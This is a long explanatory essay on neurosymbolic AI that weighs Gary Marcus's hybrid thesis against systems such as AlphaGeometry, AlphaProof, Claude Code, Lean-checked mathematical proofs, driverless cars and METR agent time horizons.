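Only two of the combinations add up to 8. The probability of 3 + 5 is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and that of 8 + 0 is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The logic program therefore gives the correct sum a probability of 0.45. The error is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80, and would be zero if the probability were 1.

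The combination 3 + 5 contributes 93% of that 0.45, and 8 + 0 contributes 7%. So if the sum is 8, the first image is a 3 with probability 0.93 and an 8 with probability 0.07, and it can't be a 5. The gradient for each digit's raw score is the network's original probability for that digit minus the corrected one, which gives 0.60 − 0.93 = −0.33 for 3, 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23 for 8, and 0.10 for 5. Backpropagation carries these gradients back to the weights, and the resulting update makes 3 more likely and the other two less likely.

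The hybrid learned faster and became more accurate than a network trained to map the two images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. A longer paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), explains that the ordinary network must handle 100 pairs of digits, whereas the hybrid must recognize only ten digits. With 30,000 training examples, though, the difference in accuracy was not very large.

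The hybrid's clearer advantage was in generalization. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program, though somewhat less accurately because errors in reading the digits accumulate. In another test, the programmer supplied a sorting procedure and left the network to learn only when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 perfectly. Marcus's networks of the 1990s lacked this kind of generalization, but here the programmer provided it by writing a loop that works for any length. Training time rose from 11 seconds for lists of two to 245 seconds for lists of six.

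A network can get the sums right without having learned the digits. If a 3 and a 5 only appeared together in training, the network could read them as 1 and 7 and still get every sum right. Training on varied sums prevents this in the digit example, but in a more complicated problem it may be hard to know whether the network's symbols mean what the programmer intended.

### AlphaGeometry

In January 2024, a team at Google DeepMind and New York University published AlphaGeometry, a hybrid system for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a loop between a language model and a deduction engine.

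The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra to the facts it has, adds whatever follows, and continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts. It can't draw an extra point or line, which many proofs need. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. If the engine gets stuck, the language model proposes a construction, such as "let D be the midpoint of BC." The engine can then derive BD = DC. The triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides match and the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems the loop repeats. One problem from the 2015 olympiad needed three extra points.

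The language model learned to propose constructions without training on any human proofs. The team generated nearly a billion random starting diagrams, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. This produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9% of which used an extra construction. The team trained the model from scratch on the whole set, then trained it further on that 9%.

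The researchers tested different combinations of parts on 30 olympiad problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Geometric rules | 7 |
| Geometric and algebraic rules | 14 |
| The same rules, with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same rules, with constructions from human-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average gold medalist would have solved about 26. The trained network added 11 problems to what the engine could solve alone. GPT-4 added only one, so attaching a language model to the engine was not enough by itself.

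Improvements to the symbolic side later narrowed the gap. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reexamined Wu's method, an older algebraic technique that Trinh and colleagues had reported as solving 10 problems. Combined with other symbolic methods, it performed roughly as well as a silver medalist without any neural network. Adding it to AlphaGeometry brought the hybrid above the average gold medalist.

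The next version, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original (Chervonyi, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). Part of the gain came from a richer formal language, since better reasoning can't help with a problem the system can't express. The new language could express 88% of the problems, up from 66%, so the new version solved about 95% of the problems it could express and the old one about 82%.

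### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, divides the work similarly in algebra and number theory. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is built around the proof checker Lean. A network with 3 billion weights reads the current state of a proof, suggests the next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions, and Lean rejects any invalid step.

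AlphaProof's network first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. A language model then translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones, and AlphaProof practiced by trying to prove or disprove each one. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practice on them because each was a precise statement that was either provable or not. Lean checked every attempt, and the network learned from those that succeeded.

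At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But experts first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof then took two or three days to find each of its solutions, training further on variations of the problem during that time. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

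AI systems have since surpassed these results. Language models writing proofs in ordinary prose reached gold-medal scores in 2025, and AI proved much harder theorems in 2026. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are still good examples of what the neural and symbolic parts each contribute, because their developers published the designs in detail.

### A robot and three blocks

Robots are a harder test because a robot must recognize and grasp objects, real or simulated, before a plan is useful. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which a simulated robot arm stacks blocks instead of disks. Marcus cited these Tufts researchers' Tower of Hanoi results in support of the Apple puzzle study.

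The hybrid uses a neural detector to locate the blocks, a classical planner to choose the moves, and small trained networks to carry them out. It learned the planner's rules from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, with human labels for the steps, and its training included no complete games. The team trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They tested one version of π0 given only the instruction to play the game, and another given a correct plan one step at a time.

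| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Marcus described this as another failure of neural networks to generalize, but Duggan and colleagues attribute the three-block failures "primarily" to errors in carrying out the moves. The success rates support their explanation. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each succeeds with probability 0.87, all seven succeed with probability 0.87⁷, or about 38%, close to the 34% that π0 achieved. For the hybrid, 0.99⁷ is about 93%, close to its 95%. The estimate is rough because π0's failures tended to come early, but the hybrid's steadier grip could account for nearly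 all of the difference without any advantage in planning.

The four-block results are better evidence for Marcus. The four-block game takes 15 moves, so by the same estimate π0 should have completed about 12% of its attempts, but it completed none. It appeared to repeat the three-block routine, which starts by moving the top block to the right, but the four-block game requires moving it to the middle. The version with a correct plan made the same mistake even though it was told where to put the block.

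A neural planner might have done much of the symbolic planner's job. When given the rules and pictures of the start and the goal, GPT-5 wrote the shortest possible plan 84% of the time. But the other 16% of its plans were invalid, and each plan took about a minute.

The hybrid took about 80 times less energy to train than π0, not counting π0's original training, which would widen the gap. But π0 can learn many other tasks, while the hybrid only stacks blocks, and Marcus acknowledges that it is purpose-built. In *SkipVLA* (2026), a test on a real robot, a classical planner took over some of the work of two neural controllers. This cut energy use by 52% for one controller and 29% for the other, counting only successful trials. These savings are useful but much smaller than the roughly tenfold difference per attempt in the Tufts simulation.

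Planners have also helped with longer household tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model picks out the few facts that matter for a task, and a symbolic planner then works out the actions. The system completed 90 to 99.5% of tasks in two simulated households, and small models with a planner did better than much larger models without one.

### Marcus's four steps

Combining the two kinds of system is only the beginning of the program that Marcus set out in *The Next Decade in AI*. He proposed four steps towards robust AI:

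1. Hybrid architectures, which combine learning from data with operations on variables.
2. Large stores of knowledge, much of it abstract and about causes. An example is that if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's color and whatever the liquid.
3. Reasoning, to draw conclusions from this knowledge.
4. Cognitive models, which are internal records of what exists in a situation and how it is changing.

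Marcus's central claim was that no system could be robust without a cognitive model, which he compared to the record a video game keeps of each character's position, health and possessions. GPT-2 had no such record. Given a prompt in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, it produced a continuation that placed the clothes "at my mom's house." Later models get such examples right, so they may keep a record of this kind internally.

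He supported the first step with hybrids that already worked, including AlphaGo and Google Search, which combined neural networks with a large database of facts. He also pointed out that developers don't always describe their systems as hybrids. In 2019, OpenAI presented a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a network controlled the fingers. By Marcus's count, OpenAI's paper used the word "neural" 13 times but never "symbolic" or "hybrid."

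Six years later, Belle and Marcus (2026) reviewed the field in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* and called hybrids "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient. They describe a "broad church" with no common framework or programming method. The unsolved problems they list include how much knowledge people should supply, how much the system should learn, and which kind of logic is best. A network trained to respect a rule may still break it afterwards, because the rule is only one influence on its weights. An external program that blocks every answer that breaks the rule is safer in this respect.

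Their argument that a separate logical solver is necessary is less convincing than their account of the problems. They say that logical reasoning must still work when the names in a problem change, and that a solver seems unavoidable because language models struggle with this. But networks have learned to bind variables and apply rules to new words, and changing the names in school mathematics problems barely affected GPT-4o's performance. The remaining unreliability is a reason to use a solver where one exists, but it does not show that better networks would still need one.

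Belle and Marcus leave open what counts as a hybrid. In a footnote, they call it a "nuanced point of debate" whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. If any program counts, their thesis predicts very little, because almost every AI product, including coding agents such as Claude Code, satisfies it.

### Sutton, LeCun and Hinton

Sutton's bitter lesson counts against designs that rely on hand-written knowledge, which he says complicates a method and makes it harder to improve with more computing power. AlphaGeometry partly supports him, since its trained network proposed more useful constructions than human-written heuristics did. More training data also helped, as the system solved 25 problems with the full set of examples and 21 with a fifth of them. But AlphaGeometry kept its hand-written rules of deduction, which solved nearly half the problems by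 themselves. Stockfish, the strongest chess program as of late 2025, also pairs a network with a symbolic tree of moves. Sutton's lesson is persuasive about hand-written strategies but less so about exact rules, such as those of chess or logic, which more data can't improve.

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Meta, objected to combining neural and symbolic parts. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, he said that training basically requires every part of a system to be differentiable, meaning small changes in its input produce measurable changes in its output. He saw no need for a special mechanism for symbols, since people have "patterns of activities in neurons." But he did want networks that could reason, and he didn't mind if others called them neurosymbolic.

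DeepProbLog meets the technical objection by making the logic differentiable, though its training times suggest that this becomes computationally demanding. AlphaProof avoids the problem because its reinforcement learning needs only the result of Lean's check on each attempt. In 2020, Marcus replied to similar objections about the brain that nobody has shown it lacks machinery for symbols, and that AI could use such machinery even if the brain doesn't. AI already runs on floating-point chips, which the brain doesn't have.

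Geoffrey Hinton has been more dismissive. In 2015 he compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the substance physicists once wrongly believed light needed to travel. He also called European investment in hybrid systems a "huge mistake" and compared such systems to gasoline engines in the era of electric cars. Marcus complained in 2020 that Hinton had not explained his reasons at any length in recent years. The aether comparison counts against the claim that intelligence requires explicit symbols, but not against using symbols where they help. For example, AlphaGeometry's deduction engine helped, whether or not people reason in a similar way.

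### Putting the world into symbols

The practical objections are harder to answer. Cyc took thousands of person-years, and Marcus himself wrote that the payoff had not been compelling. Asim Munawar, who directed neurosymbolic research at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that encoding all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed." He also rejected hybrids whose separate neural and symbolic parts exchange messages, and favored networks in which the two are the same thing. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI thus disagree about designs like AlphaGeometry.

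Learning can reduce the work of writing knowledge by hand, as it did for the stacking robot, but something must still translate the world into the program's symbols. Marcus and Lenat had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language. The result looked right at first, but it stated that the date was touching the object. A logic engine would reason correctly from that statement and reach a nonsensical conclusion.

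Networks have since become much better translators, and the household system shows that extracting only a few relevant facts can make the job manageable. But its simulated homes have a fixed set of objects and actions, so the researchers knew beforehand which symbols the planner would need. A robot in a real kitchen might have to deal with a cracked glass or a child's drawing taped to the oven door, and the planner can account for these only if someone has provided symbols for them or the system can invent its own.

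## Whether coding agents and AI mathematics confirm the hybrid thesis

Computer code and mathematics largely avoid the problem of translating the world into symbols, because people already write them in exact notation. AI has also recently advanced most visibly in these two fields, often with a language model and ordinary software working together. Marcus takes this as confirmation that the industry has adopted his view without admitting it.

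### Python, Grok 4 and a crossword

Marcus set out the argument in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), starting from the code interpreter, the Python tool that OpenAI gave its models in 2023. In 2018 Hinton had told a G7 audience that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside." Marcus answered that a code interpreter is exactly such a program.

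Marcus's main evidence was a chart from the launch of Grok 4, a very large model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Without tools, additional computing power raised the score by less and less, and the score leveled off far below 100%. With tools, the scores were much higher. Marcus took the leveling off as evidence against the scaling hypothesis and the higher scores with tools as evidence for symbols, though he noted that the units on the horizontal axis were unclear.

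He also looked at how two OpenAI systems drew crossword grids. ChatGPT, apparently without running any code, produced a grid in which 4 down read RCRCT, but reported the word as REACT. The reasoning model o3 built correct grids quickly when it wrote a program. Because the two systems differed in both the model and the use of code, the comparison can't show which made the difference.

### What print.ts does

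On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code. A routine update had included a file for internal debugging, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Marcus responded in April with *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, in which he said that Claude Code was that advance and that the leak proved it was not pure deep learning. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He described a file called print.ts as its 3,167-line "kernel." By his account, it matched patterns with a big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized.

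His figures for the branches and nesting match those in *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), another account of the code, but his description of what the file does is much less accurate. *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a software engineer's critique of the leaked code, explains that the 3,167 lines are a single function and repeats a programmer's list of what it does: it runs the agent's main loop, responds when the user interrupts, limits the rate of requests, signs in to Amazon's cloud service, loads plug-ins, manages connections to outside tools and switches between models. The programmer thought it should have been eight to ten separate modules.

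Most of these jobs would appear in any large program that talks to a server. The product needs them, but jobs like signing in to a cloud service don't help work out why a program crashes. Even the main loop may be mostly in another file, the 1,729-line query.ts, where *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) locates it. The pattern matching that attracted the most attention was in a third file, whose code searches the user's messages for swear words and words like "awful" to detect frustration.

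Marcus would have a better case if he had pointed to the tools instead. The leaked code lets the model read and edit files and run commands. When the model runs a program, the compiler reports errors exactly and the tests either pass or fail, so the model can correct mistakes it would otherwise miss. This is a real hybrid in which a network calls symbolic programs. The model still decides which command to run and what to change afterwards.

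Boris Cherny, Anthropic's lead engineer for Claude Code, said in March 2026 that the product was "100% written by Claude Code." Anthropic never defined how it measured such percentages, and engineers directed the work. But if the statement is even roughly true, a language model wrote most of the symbolic code that Marcus credits for Claude Code's success.

### When any program counts

Programmers on the forum Hacker News objected to the 2025 essay in the thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*. One summarized Marcus as arguing that Python is symbolic and Python helps, so he was right all along. By that standard, the commenter wrote, the major AI companies had been "winning" since 2022.

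Every language model runs inside ordinary software. In an interview for World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, Marcus said that the harness "is really symbolic AI" and gave loops, conditionals and Python interpreters as examples. But he classifies GPT-2 as a pure language model, although it also needs a loop to generate text. He hasn't explained where he draws the line between that loop and Claude Code's.

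He relies on François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, for his definition. Chollet wrote that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, as AlphaGo was, and that these definitions are universally accepted. They are not, since Belle and Marcus themselves treat the status of a Python interpreter as open to debate. Artur d'Avila Garcez, who works on neurosymbolic AI, presented the field in 2025 as an alternative to ever more computing power, chain-of-thought prompting and alignment by reinforcement learning. Current coding agents depend heavily on all of these, so they fit his description poorly.

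Marcus can reply that leading researchers had dismissed even this much, a point another commenter in the Hacker News thread also made. Besides his remark about programs, Hinton told the journalist Karen Hao in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything." Scientific American reported that LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Anyone who took these statements literally would not have expected the best AI products to depend on Python, and Marcus deserves credit for expecting something like it.

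That settles who was too dismissive, but not whether symbols explain the products' success. Moreover, Hinton mainly objected to people writing knowledge into the system by hand. With a code interpreter, people supply the Python language, but the network writes each program itself.

### Changing one part at a time

The hybrid thesis is more informative if it predicts the effect of changing only one part of a system. One test is to run the same model with and without tools. If the tools help a great deal, and keep helping as models improve, that supports Marcus. Another test is to run older and newer models in the same harness. If the newer ones do much better, the harness can't explain the improvement. And if a new model can do without tools what an old one could do only with them, the symbolic part was a temporary aid.

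Several results already described come close to one test or the other.

| What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | The harness | 63% or 99% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| AlphaGeometry's deduction engine | The language model proposing constructions | 15 of 30 problems with GPT-4, 25 with a specially trained network |
| Least-to-most prompts for SCAN | The language model | 60.7%, 76.0% or 99.7% |

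The AlphaGeometry comparison is the clearest because the researchers also tested the symbolic engine without a network and GPT-4 without the engine. Both parts mattered, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the success was symbolic. The specially trained network did better than GPT-4 because it learned from proofs the engine had generated, not because it was larger. This supports Marcus's position more than the scaling hypothesis.

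The Grok 4 chart is a weaker test of the hybrid thesis than it looks. "Tools" can include a search engine, which helps on an exam of academic knowledge by supplying facts, not by handling variables or rules. A model trained to use tools may also do unusually badly without them.

Marcus makes a claim about what caused coding agents' success but offers no comparison of either kind to support it. His earlier writing counts against that claim. In July 2025 he wrote that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on complex tasks that require reasoning, because the code still comes from a network that depends on similarity to its training examples. Loops, conditionals and Python interpreters were available then. In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT had already put GPT-4 in a loop with tools, and they tended to get stuck. If agents that once fell apart are now the biggest advance since the language model,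 something besides the presence of symbolic code must have improved. Better models are the most likely explanation, though harnesses also improved, and more training is not the same as a bigger network.

### OpenAI's October results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven.

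One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Others gave methods for multiplying integers and computing Fourier transforms in slightly fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes a result in quantum computing that was the opposite of what most experts expected. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found its proof horribly written but said that it invents "a completely new bizarre code" by a recursive construction. These reactions are hard to reconcile with the view that the model only recombines familiar solutions.

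People guided the model very little. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One exception to the standard procedure was a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

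Lean's contribution is harder to establish. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, or about 156. OpenAI promised to add more "as we obtain them," so it had written arguments for the other 216 or so before it had complete formal proofs. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. A proof checker is therefore not necessary for every result of this kind.

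But Lean can contribute to a result that has no finished Lean proof. OpenAI did not disclose whether the model could call Lean while it searched, or whether Lean had checked its answers to practice problems during training. Marcus asked in October whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with the checker. The answer matters for his thesis because, if Lean helped only in training, the system that found the proofs could still be pure deep learning. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate, but OpenAI had released figures for the number of problems it attempted.

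When Lean verifies a theorem, readers can't assume that it checked the argument in the paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a study of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The study found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, although the Lean proof does establish the theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

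Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close to its predicted value as possible. Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that in August 2026 Claude could not prove the conjecture, although it made significant progress on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalization of the conjecture to related functions.

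*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes the collaboration. Mathematicians had long since proved an analogous statement about objects called function fields. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. This led the two of them to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √X steps for a sum of length X, which Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs." He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

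The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge published no English version, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Lean provided certainty that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they confirmed the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves that statement and not an easier one. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann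 Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This is the best example so far of a symbolic program doing what a network can't. If an unchecked author got each line right with probability 0.999999, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would be about 1 in 24 million. Networks have trouble carrying out long procedures exactly, and where a checker exists, it removes that weakness by rejecting bad steps. But Lean could not have supplied the ideas, such as using a chain of theta lifts.

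### The Deep Blue comparison

Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but warned against reading too much into it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he compared it to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which he regards as special-purpose brute force. He argued that an exceptional mathematician had guided Claude for months, and he thought current AI could not have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, to which hundreds or even thousands of people had contributed more than two million lines. He said that nothing comparable exists for medicine or business and that formal checking is difficult in most fields. As far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques.

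The point about guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge chose the approach and nobody has shown that Claude would have found it without him. The point does not apply to most of OpenAI's October results, which needed only one prompt. Marcus raised his doubt about new techniques two days after the announcement, and it conflicts with Alpöge's letter, although other mathematicians will need time to judge how original the ideas are. The proof may also not stay so long, since a shortened version appeared on November 25.

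Deep Blue is a poor comparison in one important respect. It could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose language model that also writes software and answers questions about tax law. The special-purpose parts of the mathematical system were Lean and its library. "Brute force" also seems the wrong description of the October results if they typically took three hours of a commercial chatbot's computing time.

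The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the most forceful reply to Marcus, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky argues that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test," including improving AI itself. He adds that because people had for three decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, no one can say that AI merely solved a famous problem that happened to be easy for it.

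Marcus and Yudkowsky agree more than their tone suggests, because both expect the most progress where answers can be tested. Marcus predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far that looks right. They disagree about how much can be tested. Computer programs often can be, though tests catch only some of their faults. A new drug can be tested too, but a trial takes years, whereas Lean can reject thousands of bad proofs in the time it takes to enroll a patient. There may be no agreed test of how well someone negotiates a contract.

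Marcus's responses to the two successes are also in tension. He credits symbolic code for Claude Code's success and calls it a change of paradigm, but he cites Claude's dependence on Lean as a reason to expect little from its mathematics. The two views are consistent, because he has always said that hybrids are necessary but not sufficient. But if he is right, we can infer very little from the presence of a symbolic part about how far a system's abilities will extend beyond the field in which it succeeded.

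## Error rates and rare cases in deployed systems

The proof checker Lean can easily reject thousands of bad proofs, so a mathematician needs only one that works. A driverless car has to act on what it perceives the first time, and people who ask a chatbot a question often have no quick way to check the answer. For systems like these, the error rate matters as much as the best performance.

### The outlier argument

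Marcus has long argued that error rates will stay too high in unusual situations, which he calls outliers or edge cases. He set out the argument in a 2016 interview with the website Edge, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*. Systems that learn from examples do worst where they have few examples. Rare situations provide few by definition, and new ones keep arising. A driver who knows little about parades can still see that the street is full of people and decide to wait, but Marcus thought the driverless cars of the time were only memorizing.

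How much errors matter depends on the job. Marcus pointed out that nobody minds if a program recommends three good books and a bad one, but a driverless car has to be right almost every time. A household robot must never make certain mistakes, such as putting the cat in the dishwasher.

In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Gary Marcus discusses a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had explained that a system with no such trailer in its training images may fail to recognize one. Marcus wants cars to have a general rule against hitting large objects, whatever their orientation. He concludes that nobody who understands the problem can think AGI is close, because it still has no general solution.

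Whether more data solves the problem depends on how many kinds of rare situations there are and how often each occurs. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 10 million miles on average. A car then encounters one of them about every 100 miles. After 50 million miles, a fleet has encountered each kind an average of five times, and fewer than 1% of the kinds are still missing from its data. A car then encounters one of those missing kinds about once in 15,000 miles, which is roughly a year's driving for an American.

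Suppose instead there are a million kinds of rare situation, each ten times rarer. A car still meets one every 100 miles, but after the same 50 million miles the fleet still hasn't met about 61% of the kinds, and a car meets a new one every 165 miles. Marcus's argument depends on a tail about this long. It also depends on a system learning little about one rare situation from another, which the experiments on compositional generalization were meant to test.

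### Driverless cars

Driving is the best test of the argument because companies have worked on it for years, and the industry had received more than $100 billion by 2023. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), Marcus recalls a 2016 New York Times article that began "Autonomous cars have arrived." He had said that year that the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain and anything unfamiliar. In 2023 he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem.

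He wrote the essay just after California let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, run their cars around the clock throughout San Francisco. Within a week, one car had got stuck in wet concrete, and ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control center. He added that every driverless car on public roads still had a person on board or someone watching remotely who could help.

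A much worse accident followed in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. The accident was certainly an outlier, but it does not fit very well with Marcus's remedy, symbolic systems, which he writes "have always been good for outliers." Pulling over after a collision is a sensible general rule, but applying it safely depends on accurate perception, and the car failed to recognize that a person was underneath it.

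Waymo has done far better. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and the distance is too short to compare deaths. Americans have about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over the same distance. But even if the true reduction in serious-injury crashes is much smaller than 85%, Waymo's cars still have fewer of them than human drivers.

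Unusual situations still cause trouble for deployed systems. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many of them sent confirmation requests to remote staff, who answer queries but don't normally steer the cars. The requests piled up, and cars blocked intersections. Practice at single dark signals would not have revealed what happens when hundreds of cars send requests at once.

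Marcus was right that rare situations would delay driverless cars for years, but wrong if he meant that companies had to solve the problem in general before the cars could be safer than people. Human drivers cause many of their crashes in ordinary conditions because they are drunk, tired or distracted, so a car that avoids those crashes can be safer overall even if it sometimes fails in strange ways. Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures the distance to solid objects by laser, so they can detect a trailer that their networks cannot classify.

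Waymo's success is weaker evidence about general AI, because Waymo operates only in familiar areas and a system meant to do any cognitive task could not be limited in this way. Waymo maps its streets in advance, keeps people on call and adds cities gradually. At the end of 2025 it was selling rides in five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### How small errors add up

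Long tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi are difficult even without rare situations, because every extra step is another chance to fail. If any mistake ruins the result, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step. At 99.9% reliability, it succeeds 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task still succeeds only 37% of the time.

Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this arithmetic may be too pessimistic. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures agents' performance on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks of different lengths. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the
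times of the people who completed it successfully, who are skilled and have about five years' experience on average. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It measures how difficult the work is, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

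Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it takes a human. The agent's success rate on a task of length t is then 0.5 raised to the power t/T, where T is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-day task would succeed a quarter of the time on a two-day task.

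Under the model, the horizon for any success rate p is T · ln(p)/ln(0.5). The table applies this formula to OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted horizon for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes (measured) |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 44 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 21 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 2 minutes |

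*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, reports that METR's own 80% figure for GPT-5 was 25 minutes. That is well below the prediction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which he considered close enough given the noise. Other METR figures for the same model, quoted in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), are 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of slightly more than a third, so the ratio is evidently hard to measure.

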